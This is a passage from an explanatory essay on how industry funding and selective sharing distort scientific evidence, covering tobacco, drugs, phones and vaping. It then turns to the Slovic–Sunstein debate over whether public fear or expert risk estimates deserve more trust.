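The person then learns that obesity has risen. The products add up to 0.656, and the two rows in which drinks are a cause make up 0.504 of that, so the credence that drinks are a cause rises to 0.504/0.656, or 0.77. Next, the person learns from good research that lack of exercise is definitely a cause. Only the first and third rows are still possible, and the credence in drinks falls to 0.216/(0.216 + 0.128), or 0.63. The research was not about drinks, but it reversed nearly all of the increase in credence that came from learning about the rise in obesity.

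Statisticians call this effect "explaining away". For example, a sneezing person is less likely to suspect a cold after hearing that the pollen count is high. Given only the evidence in the earlier example, 0.63 is the right credence. If the research had instead ruled out lack of exercise, the credence in drinks as a cause would have risen to 0.92. Research on other causes is therefore not inherently biased, but it favours the sponsor because the sponsor can choose to promote causes that are likely to prove real.

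O'Connor and Freeborn also give a version in which the person is unsure how strong each cause is. When the person learns that lack of exercise has a stronger effect, their estimate of the chance that sugary drinks alone would cause a rise in obesity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. But this version requires their overall estimate of the chance of a rise to stay the same. Someone could just as reasonably keep their old view of sugary drinks and conclude that a rise was more likely than they had thought.

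Distraction should also work less well on people who have seen the right comparison. The person in the example knows only that obesity has risen. Someone who knows that smokers get lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers has much stronger evidence. By the argument Cornfield and colleagues made against Fisher, asbestos can explain that difference only if smokers are at least ten times as likely to have been exposed to it. News about asbestos therefore gives that person little reason to doubt that smoking causes cancer, though it could still mislead many people who knew only that lung cancer was becoming more common.

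O'Connor and Freeborn describe how a sponsor can promote something that supposedly prevents the harm, as cigarette companies did with filters. In their example, belief in such a remedy lowers confidence that the product is causing a known harm from 0.93 to 0.75. This tactic usually depends on false claims, because a remedy that worked would leave little harm to hide.

A sponsor can also draw attention to the harmful side effects of a policy it dislikes. American politicians backed by oil and gas interests have blamed offshore wind turbines for whale deaths, and others have emphasised the birds that turbines kill. Suppose a policy has an 80 per cent chance of a benefit worth 1 and a 50 per cent chance of a harm worth −1, so its expected value is 0.3. If new evidence raises the chance of the harm to 90 per cent, the expected value falls to −0.1, and the policy looks harmful overall. That calculation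 is sound if the figures are right, but it misleads people who hear about the birds that turbines kill and not about the greater harm that fossil fuels do to birds.

Rival sponsors may partly offset each other's influence. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry paid for research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups paid for research on sugar and heart disease. Historians who studied the sugar industry's grants found little evidence that the money had affected the quality of the research. The public could have learned from both lines of research, but only if it heard about both.

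### Industrial selection

A sponsor can also mislead the scientists themselves, which can change the measured risk as well as the perceived one. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) describes how this happened with a group of heart drugs.

An irregular heartbeat triggers most heart attacks, and in the 1970s many cardiologists hoped that drugs to suppress it would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might sometimes make the problem worse, and his colleagues tested them by counting deaths. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular. These tests took days or weeks instead of years and made the drugs look effective.

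Drug companies funded the researchers who measured heartbeats. Morganroth published widely, chaired a conference on how the US drug regulator should judge drugs for irregular heartbeats, and sat on advisory panels. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and started testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

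Holman and Bruner argue that this could happen without anyone being corrupt. Morganroth held much the same views before and after working with the companies. The companies picked researchers whose methods already suited them and gave those researchers the money to become influential, a process Holman and Bruner call industrial selection.

Their simulation resembles the one by Weatherall and colleagues, with 20 scientists comparing two options. This time withholding the drug is the better option, succeeding 50 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the drug. But scientists use different methods, so the drug looks better to some than to others. A company gives extra money to scientists whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, and they use it to run more trials. Scientists occasionally leave, and each newcomer learns the methods of an existing scientist.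 More productive scientists are more likely to train newcomers.

Suppose each of the 19 remaining scientists runs 75 trials a round, which gives each a 5.3 per cent chance of training the next newcomer. If a company pays one of them to run another 100 trials, that scientist's chance rises to 175/1,525, or 11.5 per cent. Over many rounds, the methods the company favours spread through the field. Meanwhile, the funded scientist's results carry more weight with colleagues.

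In the simulations, even small amounts of company money made the scientific community much less likely to settle on the better option. The scientists are rational and don't change their views when they receive money, so conflicts of interest can't explain the result. The money had no such effect when all the scientists used equally good methods, because the company had no reason to fund one over another.

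Independent funding can make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded any scientist who ran at least a certain number of trials. If the threshold was 75, a scientist who could run only 60 trials alone would reach it with 20 more funded by industry, and would then receive public money as well. The agency improved the community's beliefs only when it ignored industry-funded trials in choosing whom to fund. Real agencies might find that difficult, because they would have to disregard good work by some applicants.

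O'Connor and Freeborn propose a public body that would collect industry money for a field and choose which scientists receive it, so that companies could not pick the researchers or the causes to study. They accept that industry might influence this body too. Choosing some grants by lottery could help. They also suggest requiring companies to provide context, so that Coca-Cola could publicise research on exercise only if it also mentioned the link between soft drinks and diabetes. This rule would resemble journalistic balance, but it would add a missing cause rather than give weak evidence as much space as strong evidence.

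### How much the models can show

Weatherall and colleagues claim their simulation shows that selective sharing and biased production can work. They say modelling alone can't establish that these tactics worked for tobacco, but that modelling and the historical record together give strong reason to think the tactics were an important cause of the delay in regulation and public acceptance.

The claim that the tactics can work is well supported, since the simulated policy makers can reach false conclusions even when they are rational and the scientists are honest, but the claim about tobacco is harder to support. In the simulation's most striking result, policy makers become nearly certain of a falsehood. That does not match the Gallup polls, in which the share of Americans who rejected the link between smoking and lung cancer fell by almost half between 1954 and 1964. The polls look more like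 the simulated cases in which the propagandist only delays people in learning the truth. The simulation also suggests that an effect as large as smoking's should be hard to hide.

The philosopher of science Šešelja argues that highly idealised simulations of this kind, when first proposed, typically show only that something is logically possible. On this view, a simulation must show more than that before anyone can use it to explain a real event. By contrast, Weatherall and colleagues say their own model is realistic enough to describe a process that could really occur, because historians have already documented the tactics.

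The most important assumption is that policy makers take every result at face value. A policy maker who knew that 20 scientists were at work, and that the propagandist passed on every result favouring A, could learn whether B is better from the propagandist alone. About five of the 20 ten-trial studies should favour A if B is better, and about ten if B is worse. Receiving only five would therefore multiply the odds that B is better by about 15.

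To use this defence, people have to know how many studies exist, and the public rarely does. They also have to recognise the propagandist, who may be a respected scientist. Weatherall and colleagues left adjusting for a source's motives to future work, and Fang, Hawkins and colleagues have since modelled listeners who do this. In one of their examples, a researcher funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but doesn't mention that most did not. But in earlier work, O'Connor and Weatherall found that some apparently reasonable rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

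### Models from 2025 and 2026

Schöppl (2025) argues in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* that models with only two options oversimplify science. A choice between two treatments may suit drug trials, but most scientific arguments combine several kinds of evidence. In Schöppl's simulation, 30 scientists use nine pieces of evidence to try to work out whether a hypothesis is true. They know how the evidence relates to the hypothesis, and they share their findings with their contacts.

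Schöppl then made a quarter of the simulated scientists serve industry in one of two ways. In some populations, they looked for the least informative evidence, which took up time that their contacts could have spent on something useful and increased the community's average error. In others, they shared only true evidence that happened to point the wrong way. This did more damage, roughly doubling the average error between steps 10 and 50 of the 100-step simulation. The error then shrank but stayed above that of a community without industry influence.

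The community recovered because it had only nine facts to discover, so even an industry scientist who shared a misleading fact helped complete the picture. In the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, new studies keep appearing, so the propagandist never runs out of misleading ones. Some real questions are more like Schöppl's, with a fixed set of facts to find. Others, such as the risk of second-hand smoke, are more like Weatherall's, because epidemiologists can keep running small studies indefinitely and some will always find nothing. A sponsor that only needs to delay a law would benefit in either case.

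Schöppl considers the simulation a best case for the truth because its scientists reason perfectly, nobody falsifies anything, and industry funding doesn't make anyone more influential. Schöppl therefore treats it as evidence that industry influence is a plausible threat, not as an estimate of how large that threat is.

Other recent simulations study propaganda more generally. *Flooding the Zone*, by Hahn, Assaad and Schöppl, examines the tactic of filling a public debate with irrelevant or distracting information. This resembles industrial distraction, but the information doesn't have to concern another cause of the same harm. In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026), a propagandist spreads falsehoods, seeks out large audiences and flatters supporters in private conversations. The study examines whether a network resists this propaganda better when its members discuss more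 varied topics. Even if it does, this defence might not work against selective sharing. The simulated propagandist has to overcome frequent signs that the claims are false, while a propagandist who shares only true results gives no such signs.

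## How much does funding change what studies conclude?

The simulations by Weatherall and others show that sponsors can mislead people with real results, but not how often they do. To find out, researchers sort published studies by who paid for them and compare the conclusions. In research on tobacco, drugs, mobile phones and vaping, studies tend to favour whoever paid for them, a pattern called the funding effect. The name is a little misleading, because a difference between the groups does not show that the money caused it.

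### Reviews of second-hand smoke

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 articles that summarised the evidence on second-hand smoke in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94 per cent) concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13 per cent) did.

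The odds ratio is therefore (29 ÷ 2) ÷ (10 ÷ 65), or about 94. After adjusting for the articles' quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero estimated it at 88 (confidence interval 16 to 477). Bero later described the difference as "about 90 times more likely", but when an outcome is common, an odds ratio greatly overstates how much more likely it is. Authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm.

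The gap between the reviews' conclusions is still huge, given that all the authors could read much the same studies. People summarising the same research disagreed, which can't be explained the way a drug company might explain its favourable trial results, by saying that it pays mostly for trials of promising drugs. But the tobacco companies may have chosen authors who already doubted the danger. So although an author's ties to the industry were a very good guide to what a review would conclude, we can't tell whether the money changed anyone's mind.

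Barnes and Bero found no statistically significant link between a review's quality and its conclusion, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. The odds ratio for quality was 1.5, with a confidence interval from less than 0.1 to 67.5.

Readers often had no way of knowing that the industry was involved. Bero and colleagues compared 297 articles on passive smoking from conference proceedings with 100 from scientific journals. Tobacco companies or their affiliates had sponsored six of the 11 conferences. Of the conference articles, 46 per cent agreed with the industry's position, compared with 20 per cent of the journal articles. Only 22 per cent of the conference articles disclosed who had paid for the work, compared with 60 per cent of the journal articles.

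### Drugs and medical devices

Companies pay for most drug trials, so medicine provides far more studies to compare. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2017), which combined 75 papers on how sponsorship relates to the results of drug and device studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report results that favoured the sponsor's product, and 1.34 times as likely to favour it in their conclusions. If 50 in every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would.

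Companies may test drugs they have good reason to think will work, or they may compare their drugs with weak rivals. Cochrane's figures combine both effects with any influence the money has on how researchers run and report trials.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the 303 highly cited trials that companies paid for alone, and in 80 per cent of the 106 they paid for jointly with others. These rates are probably higher than in drug research generally, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial that finds a new treatment works.

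### The same drugs with different sponsors

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials that tested the same two drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

Three trials are too few to prove much, so Oostrom combined 509 published randomised trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its manufacturer, for example, 47 per cent of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31 per cent of those on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In other trials the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, an advantage of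 2 points. The difference attributable to sponsorship is therefore 14 points. Patients on the placebo also did better in the sponsored trials, so comparing only the paroxetine groups would have overstated this difference as 22 points.

The full analysis uses a regression that amounts to

reported advantage = usual advantage of this drug in this pairing + β × (1 if its maker was involved, 0 if not),

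with adjustments for the year and the scale that doctors used to rate patients. Oostrom estimated β at 0.17 standard deviations. The average advantage was 0.35, so a drug looked about 49 per cent more effective when its own maker was involved.

This design isolates the effect of funding better than Cochrane's comparison because it compares trials of the same drug against the same rival under different funders. Companies' choice of good drugs or weak rivals therefore can't explain the gap. Oostrom found that companies do both, which would inflate the gap in a simpler comparison.

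The gap was 39 per cent in pairings that included trials with no company sponsor, and 83 per cent in pairings where companies had paid for all the trials. We would expect this if sponsorship biases results, because rival companies want opposite answers and a government agency usually has no preference.

Sponsorship was not random, so sponsored trials could differ from others in ways besides funding. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average, and allowing for the time since a drug's approval reduced the estimate from 0.17 to 0.14. Differences in dose, trial length and patients' age, sex and severity of illness explained very little. Oostrom could not measure some things that might matter, such as how closely doctors monitored their patients.

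Most of the gap seems to come from unpublished trials. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 per cent had results in Oostrom's data, which suggests that about four trials exist for each one with known results. To account for the missing trials, Oostrom added copies of the 77 unpublished trials whose results were available. The sponsorship effect fell by about half under one assumption about the number of missing trials and by about 90 per cent under another. The 90 per cent figure is a rough guess because it requires counting each unpublished trial 19 times.

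Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients, which makes it harder to hide one that fails. The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after that. Other rules and habits changed at about the same time, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

### Mobile phones

Many people worry that radiation from mobile phones is harmful, and phone companies have paid for some of the research. *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 59 experiments in which researchers exposed volunteers to this kind of radiation while measuring such things as brain waves, memory or hormones. At least one statistically significant effect appeared in 4 of the 12 experiments funded only by industry, and in 9 of the 11 funded by public agencies or charities. The odds of finding an effect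 were therefore 0.11 times as high in the industry-funded experiments as in the publicly or charity-funded ones, an odds ratio calculated as (4 ÷ 8) ÷ (9 ÷ 2).

If radiation does nothing, each test still has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The typical industry study reported about 18 outcomes and the typical public one 10, so by chance alone about 60 per cent of the industry studies and 40 per cent of the public ones should have had at least one positive result. In fact, 33 per cent of the industry studies and 82 per cent of the public ones did. Outcomes measured on the same volunteers tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, so the industry's low figure may not be suspicious. The public studies' high figure is harder to explain by chance. Either some of the effects were real, or something favoured positive results.

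van Nierop, Röösli and colleagues (2010), in *Source of funding in experimental studies of mobile phone use on health*, added 75 newer experiments. Industry-funded studies were again the least likely to report effects, although there were only nine of them and the difference could have been chance. But the share of all studies reporting an effect fell from 63 to 36 per cent, and the decline remained after adjusting for who had paid. One possible reason is that better equipment stopped volunteers from noticing a phone's heat or sound, which would have told them when it was on.

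If that is right, some of the early alarming results were false, and the industry-funded studies may have been closer to the truth than the publicly funded ones. A funding effect shows that two groups of studies disagree, but not which group is wrong. The best-designed experiments in the first review had both industry and public funding.

These experiments mostly concern short-term changes in the body, not brain tumours. Epidemiologists study tumour risk, and Huss and colleagues found that public money had paid for practically all of the epidemiological research.

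### Vaping

*A conflict of interest is strongly associated with tobacco industry-favourable results* (2019) compared studies of the health effects of e-cigarettes. The odds of finding no harm were 91.5 times as high when the researchers had a moderate or strong conflict of interest, though the confidence interval runs from 11 to 771, so the size of the association is very uncertain. According to a summary of the results in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, 95.1 per cent of the studies without conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7 per cent of those with tobacco industry funding.

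However, "potential harm" is closer to a hazard than to a risk. A study that finds a toxic substance in the vapour has found potential harm, even if cigarette smoke contains far more of it. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about whether to compare vaping with clean air or with smoking.

*The fallacy of science is science* found that the odds of a result favourable to vaping were about 30 times as high with a declared tobacco industry conflict of interest, and about 3 times as high with a pharmaceutical industry one. The pharmaceutical result is odd, because some drug companies sell nicotine patches and gum, which compete with e-cigarettes. One possible explanation is that specialists in helping people quit smoking are more likely both to have worked with drug companies and to think well of vaping. If so, part of the link between tobacco money and favourable results may also reflect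 who the researchers are.

The table puts the comparisons in the same form, with the share of studies whose findings suited the industry.

| Studies | Industry money or ties | Other studies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews finding second-hand smoke not harmful | 94% | 13% | 7 |
| Phone experiments finding no significant effect | 67% | 18% | 3.7 |
| Vaping studies finding no potential harm | 92% | 5% | 19 |
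| Drug and device studies with results favouring the product | Varies | Varies | 1.27 |

Regulation may explain the much smaller ratio for drugs. Drug regulators expect randomised trials and standard measures of success, which leave a sponsor less room to influence the result, whereas someone writing a review can decide which studies to believe.

### Why quality scores miss the bias

Cochrane found that company-sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The checks also cover whether researchers assigned patients at random and kept track of them all. They are good for judging whether researchers properly tested the question they chose, but they don't cover every way a sponsor can get a favourable answer.

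A sponsor can influence what studies conclude by choosing the research question. Tobacco executives chose to fund many studies of exposure to second-hand smoke, and even an excellent study of exposure can't show whether the smoke causes disease.

A sponsor can also influence the result of a technically sound trial by choosing the rival treatment, its dose and the patients. In 1996 an analysis without company sponsorship concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort was better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which made the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Its report criticised the earlier research for giving patients on antidepressants too low a dose. Critics replied that even the herb's strongest supporters didn't expect it to work for patients as seriously depressed as those in Pfizer's trial.

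Researchers may measure many outcomes and report only those that suit the sponsor. *New image, same tactics* describes an independent review of trials sponsored by the American e-cigarette company Juul Labs. The review found that researchers had reported or properly declared only 46 per cent of the outcomes they had planned to measure. Readers can detect this selective reporting only by comparing a paper with the trial's original plan.

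Checking individual studies can't reveal the ones that were never published. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a research laboratory in Germany, and the company's executives decided which findings to release. They did not publish studies suggesting that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette, which makes up much of second-hand smoke, is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The laboratory did publish a study suggesting a link between green tea and lung cancer.

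A paper's wording can also go further than its results. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in company-sponsored studies as in others. If 90 in 100 independent papers had conclusions that matched their results, only about 75 in 100 sponsored papers would. Busy readers may see only the title, and titles also differed by funding in the first set of phone experiments. Of the 12 industry-funded papers, five had titles announcing no effect and none had a title announcing one. Of the 11 with public or charity funding, two had titles announcing no effect and four had titles announcing one.

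### The sugar industry's grant

A dispute over one article shows how hard it is to tell whether money changed a conclusion. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, agreed to pay Harvard nutrition researchers to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. Their review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, blamed fat and cholesterol, played down the evidence against sugar, and did not mention the payment.

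Cristin Kearns and colleagues (2016) found letters showing that the foundation had set the review's objective, suggested articles to include and seen drafts. The foundation paid the equivalent of about $50,000 in 2016 dollars. Kearns and colleagues concluded that the industry had used the review to cast doubt on sugar's role in heart disease.

The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer (2018) replied in *Science* that this account left out the historical context. Food companies commonly paid for nutrition research in the 1960s, and journals did not yet require authors to disclose it. The Harvard researchers already thought that saturated fat was the main problem, as did many scientists who had no funding from the sugar industry.

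Both accounts could be largely right. The grant probably didn't change the researchers' views, but it may have helped produce another prominent article favoring the industry, as Holman and Bruner's account of industrial selection would predict. Later research has mostly supported the review's advice to replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. Its readers should still have known who paid for it, because they might then have looked harder at how it treated the evidence on sugar.

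Kearns and colleagues (2017) later reported stronger evidence of interference. The sugar industry had stopped funding a rat study after early results suggested that sugar might be harmful, and the results were never published. Even if the grant to Harvard was normal for its time, ending the rat study probably kept evidence from other scientists.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares tobacco companies' funding of science with technology companies' grants to academics. It documents how common the technology grants are, but this does not establish that they change what academics conclude.

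### Funders and authors with a stake in alarm

People who study a technology can also benefit from fear of it. Huss and colleagues excluded one phone study because its funder made products that supposedly shield people from radiation. They also noted that public agencies and charities might be more likely to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, who could then overestimate harm.

Vaping provides more recent examples. Filter's *Many Flaws, Few Retractions* reports that the *Journal of Cancer Policy* retracted a 2025 review that had linked e-cigarettes to a higher risk of some cancers. Critics had found serious faults in the review's methods. Filter, an online magazine about drug policy, has a stake in the subject because its publisher has accepted grants from tobacco and vaping companies.

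Authors can also play down favorable findings. Tobacco Reporter's *‘Reverse Spin Bias’ Impacting Vape Studies* describes a commentary on 16 systematic reviews published between 2021 and 2025. Thirteen found e-cigarettes significantly more effective for quitting smoking than alternatives such as nicotine patches, but only three recommended them. The commentary treats this as bias, but it might be caution, because a reviewer can accept that e-cigarettes help people quit and still worry about unknown long-term harm or teenage users. Riccardo Polosa, who co-wrote the commentary, has declared funding from the foundation that Philip Morris International set up.

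The evidence for bias towards alarm comes mostly from individual cases like these, while the evidence for bias towards sponsors comes from hundreds of studies. Companies also have more power over what gets published. A charity may choose researchers who share its worries, but it rarely owns their data or has lawyers decide whether they can publish. Even so, scientists who want to publish have reason to prefer a positive finding to a null one, whoever funds them. Bero reports that studies of second-hand smoke took about two years longer to appear if their results weren't statistically significant. She rejects the industry's claim that such studies go unpublished, because about 20 per cent of the published articles had no significant results. But that figure doesn't show how many studies without significant results were never published.

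### Tobacco company research today

Tobacco companies now do more research than they did during the dispute over second-hand smoke. Braun and colleagues found that tobacco company employees co-wrote 575 scientific articles in 2021, up from 158 in 2009. China's state-owned tobacco company contributed to almost a third of the 8,077 such articles published up to January 2022. Most were about subjects such as chemistry, toxicology and agriculture. Public health and cancer each accounted for only about 1 per cent of the subject labels.

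The companies also present their work at conferences they don't run. Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, counted 213 scientific events that British American Tobacco or Philip Morris International attended between 2012 and 2021. The two companies presented 356 posters and 77 talks, and more than a quarter of the events were about toxicology. Matthes and colleagues see this as an attempt to gain credibility, though scientists are also supposed to present their results to experts who can criticise them.

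Funding through third parties is harder to defend. In 2017 Philip Morris International set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and promised it nearly $1 billion. In *New report*, the American anti-smoking organisation Truth Initiative says that the foundation's staff and affiliated researchers failed to disclose their tobacco industry links in scientific journals. The foundation received its last grant from the company in 2023 and later changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking.

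Several journals, including *Tobacco Control* and the PLOS journals, no longer accept research funded by tobacco companies. In *Hidden flaws in e-cigarette industry-funded studies*, Soule, Rossheim and colleagues (2025) argue that journals in general should refuse research supported by the tobacco or e-cigarette industry. Their argument is strongest for studies whose faults ordinary peer review would miss. But a ban would also keep sound studies out of journals, where independent scientists can examine them. Regulators would still have to rely on industry studies. American law, for example, requires companies to submit scientific evidence before they can sell a new nicotine product. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Zyn nicotine pouches and Juul e-cigarettes after reviewing their makers' applications.

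Cochrane's review *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* is less drastic. It includes studies with industry support but marks each one with an asterisk, and the reviewers test whether leaving them out changes the results. In the January 2025 edition, 68 of the 83 studies that reported their funding had no support from tobacco or e-cigarette companies. The review's main finding, that e-cigarettes containing nicotine help more people quit smoking than patches or gum do, therefore doesn't depend on industry-funded research.

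Deciding which studies to mark takes judgement. The November 2025 edition of *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* puts an asterisk beside one trial because its lead author had declared support from Philip Morris International, Altria and Juul Labs, although the US government's National Institute on Drug Abuse funded the trial. A reader who checked only the trial's funding would have counted it as independent.

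## When public fear and published measurements disagree, which should be trusted?

Because sponsors can tilt research, people may have reason to doubt a published measurement. But fear has sources of error too, so that doubt is not automatically a reason to trust fear instead. Paul Slovic and Cass Sunstein agree on much of the psychology of fear but have drawn nearly opposite lessons from it for governments.

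### Values or errors

Slovic's argument has four steps:

1. Experts judge a hazard mainly by how many people it is likely to kill.
2. Ordinary people also care whether those at risk consented, whether the danger falls fairly, and whether it could kill many people at once.
3. These are reasonable concerns, and a death count leaves them out.
4. Governments should therefore give weight to the public's ranking of hazards, even where it departs from the death toll.

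Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's collected essays, gives a rival argument:

1. People often get the facts about risk wrong.
2. Those errors, more than values, explain why the public and the experts disagree.
3. Elected governments respond to public fear, so they spend heavily on small dangers and neglect large ones.
4. Spending the same money better could save tens of thousands of lives.

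He concludes that officials should respond to people's values but not to their errors.

Slovic's evidence that values drive the rankings is weaker than it looks. His questionnaires suggested the features to respondents, and people may call a hazard dreadful because they believe it kills many. Sunstein adds that "dread" is almost another word for fear, and if so, it is bound to correlate with perceived risk.

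In the survey of 90 hazards, smoking ranked 9th and marijuana 85th, although both are voluntary. Sunstein suggests that respondents thought smoking was far more dangerous. That is probably right, but they had good reason to think so. The example shows that people care about death tolls, but it doesn't show that they misjudge them.

His comparison of chemicals is more telling. Pesticides ranked 7th, X-rays 30th and food preservatives 35th, and differences in consent or fairness seem unlikely to explain the gap between pesticides and preservatives. He borrows Howard Margolis's explanation that people fear a hazard most when they can see its dangers but not its benefits. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, which experts considered a small risk. They turned against the removal when it closed the schools for weeks, although the asbestos was as dangerous as before.

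Sunstein proposed asking people how many deaths they expect from each hazard and checking whether their fear follows those estimates, as it should if mistaken death tolls explain the disagreement. He thought Slovic's data on mistaken estimates already supported his own view. But in the 1979 surveys, lay people's estimates for an ordinary year were roughly right, and their risk rankings departed from those estimates, which favours Slovic. Nuclear power is the exception, because many respondents disagreed with official studies about the facts and expected a reactor disaster to kill far more people.

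Sunstein also doubts that consent is a yes-or-no matter. People choose to smoke, but many can't stop. They choose to drive, but may have no other way to get to work. He suggests asking whether people know about a danger and how hard it would be for them to avoid it. These are better questions, but in asking them Sunstein concedes a good deal to Slovic, because neither can be answered with a death count. He accepts that dangers deserve extra attention if they are hard to avoid, involve special suffering or fall mainly on children.

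Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, reply that worldviews shape experts' judgements as well as the public's, and that a democracy should not dismiss popular fears as failures of reasoning. Their argument is a good reason to let the public decide how much a catastrophe matters, but not how likely one is.

### Nuclear power as a test

Suppose a country is choosing between a reactor and another source of electricity, and its citizens think a death in a reactor accident is worse than an ordinary death. We can calculate how much worse a reactor death would have to be for the other source to look better. The table shows this calculation using death rates from Our World in Data, then again using 60,000 deaths for Chernobyl, the highest of the main projections.

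| Alternative to nuclear power | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Ordinary deaths that one nuclear death must equal | The same, if Chernobyl killed 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.04 | 1.3 | Less than 1 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 93 | 4 |
| Coal | 24.6 | 820 | 38 |

Consent and fairness barely distinguish coal from nuclear power, because people downwind of a coal plant never agreed to breathe its smoke either. The remaining difference is the prospect of catastrophe, and few people would accept 820 deaths from smoke to avoid one from a reactor. Someone who prefers coal because it seems safer is almost certainly mistaken about the facts, as Sunstein would expect. But a slight extra dislike of catastrophe is enough for someone who has the facts right to prefer wind. Whether the same is true of gas depends on the disputed death toll from Chernobyl.

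Regulators have no agreed figure for how much extra weight to give risks that people have not chosen or cannot control. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed limits on arsenic in drinking water, it tested the effect of adding 7 per cent to the value of reducing the risk for these reasons. Chauncey Starr's 1969 estimate implied a factor of about 1,000 for involuntary risks. With a range that wide, an official could justify almost any decision by appealing to consent, so officials should state the weight they use.

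Whether fear of reactors caused deaths is a separate question. The risk analyst John Graham argued that precaution after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 stopped the United States from building reactors and left it dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, answer that the building programme was already failing. By September 1974, American utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished nuclear plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Public opposition was only part of the cause, so we can't blame fear for every death from coal smoke that those plants would have prevented.

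Sunstein later made a stronger claim. According to a review of his book *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concluded that risk regulations typically kill more people than they save because they make people poorer. The reviewer objects that Sunstein had no experiments or statistical analysis to support that assumption. His earlier claim, that the money could save more lives elsewhere, doesn't rely on it, but does depend on governments spending the savings on something more effective, which they may not do.

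### Are experts better judges of risk?

Sunstein's argument also assumes that experts judge risk more accurately than other people. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, examined the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately, or even differently. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate the effects of expertise from those of social and demographic differences.

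In Slovic's surveys, about 30 per cent of white men rated almost every risk as very low, while the other 70 per cent gave ratings much like those of women and non-white men. The unworried men tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative. Even among British toxicologists, women rated risks higher than men did. If the experts in a study are mostly prosperous men, researchers may mistake the effect of social position for the effect of knowledge. The ratings also don't show whether the unworried men know the odds better or are just less bothered by them.

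Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, found only one earlier study that compared expert and lay estimates with actual death rates. The experts in that study came closer to the true figures, but the group was as small and mixed as the one Sjöberg criticised.

Some experts are in a much better position to learn than others. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, a later review of the research by Wright, Bolger and Rowe, concludes that experts often assess probabilities badly when they lack background data or seldom find out how their predictions turned out. A motor insurer finds out every year, but an engineer who estimates the odds of a reactor accident may never do so. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per year of reactor operation.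 With 70 reactors, that means an average of between one accident about every four years and one about every 360 years.

These studies test people's judgements, and a count of crashes depends much less on judgement. They therefore give us reason to trust Waymo's crash record more than an engineer's assurance or the 95 per cent estimate for vaping. They don't show that public fear is more accurate than a table of road deaths.

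### How often alarms prove false

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and judged that only four were. This finding does not support discounting new alarms on the grounds that most past ones were false.

They counted a case as a false alarm if it met two conditions. A regulator must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given "high confidence" that the risk was not real, which they defined as at least 67 per cent. The four cases were all American:

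- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided to plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate everyone against swine flu.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- The Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs.

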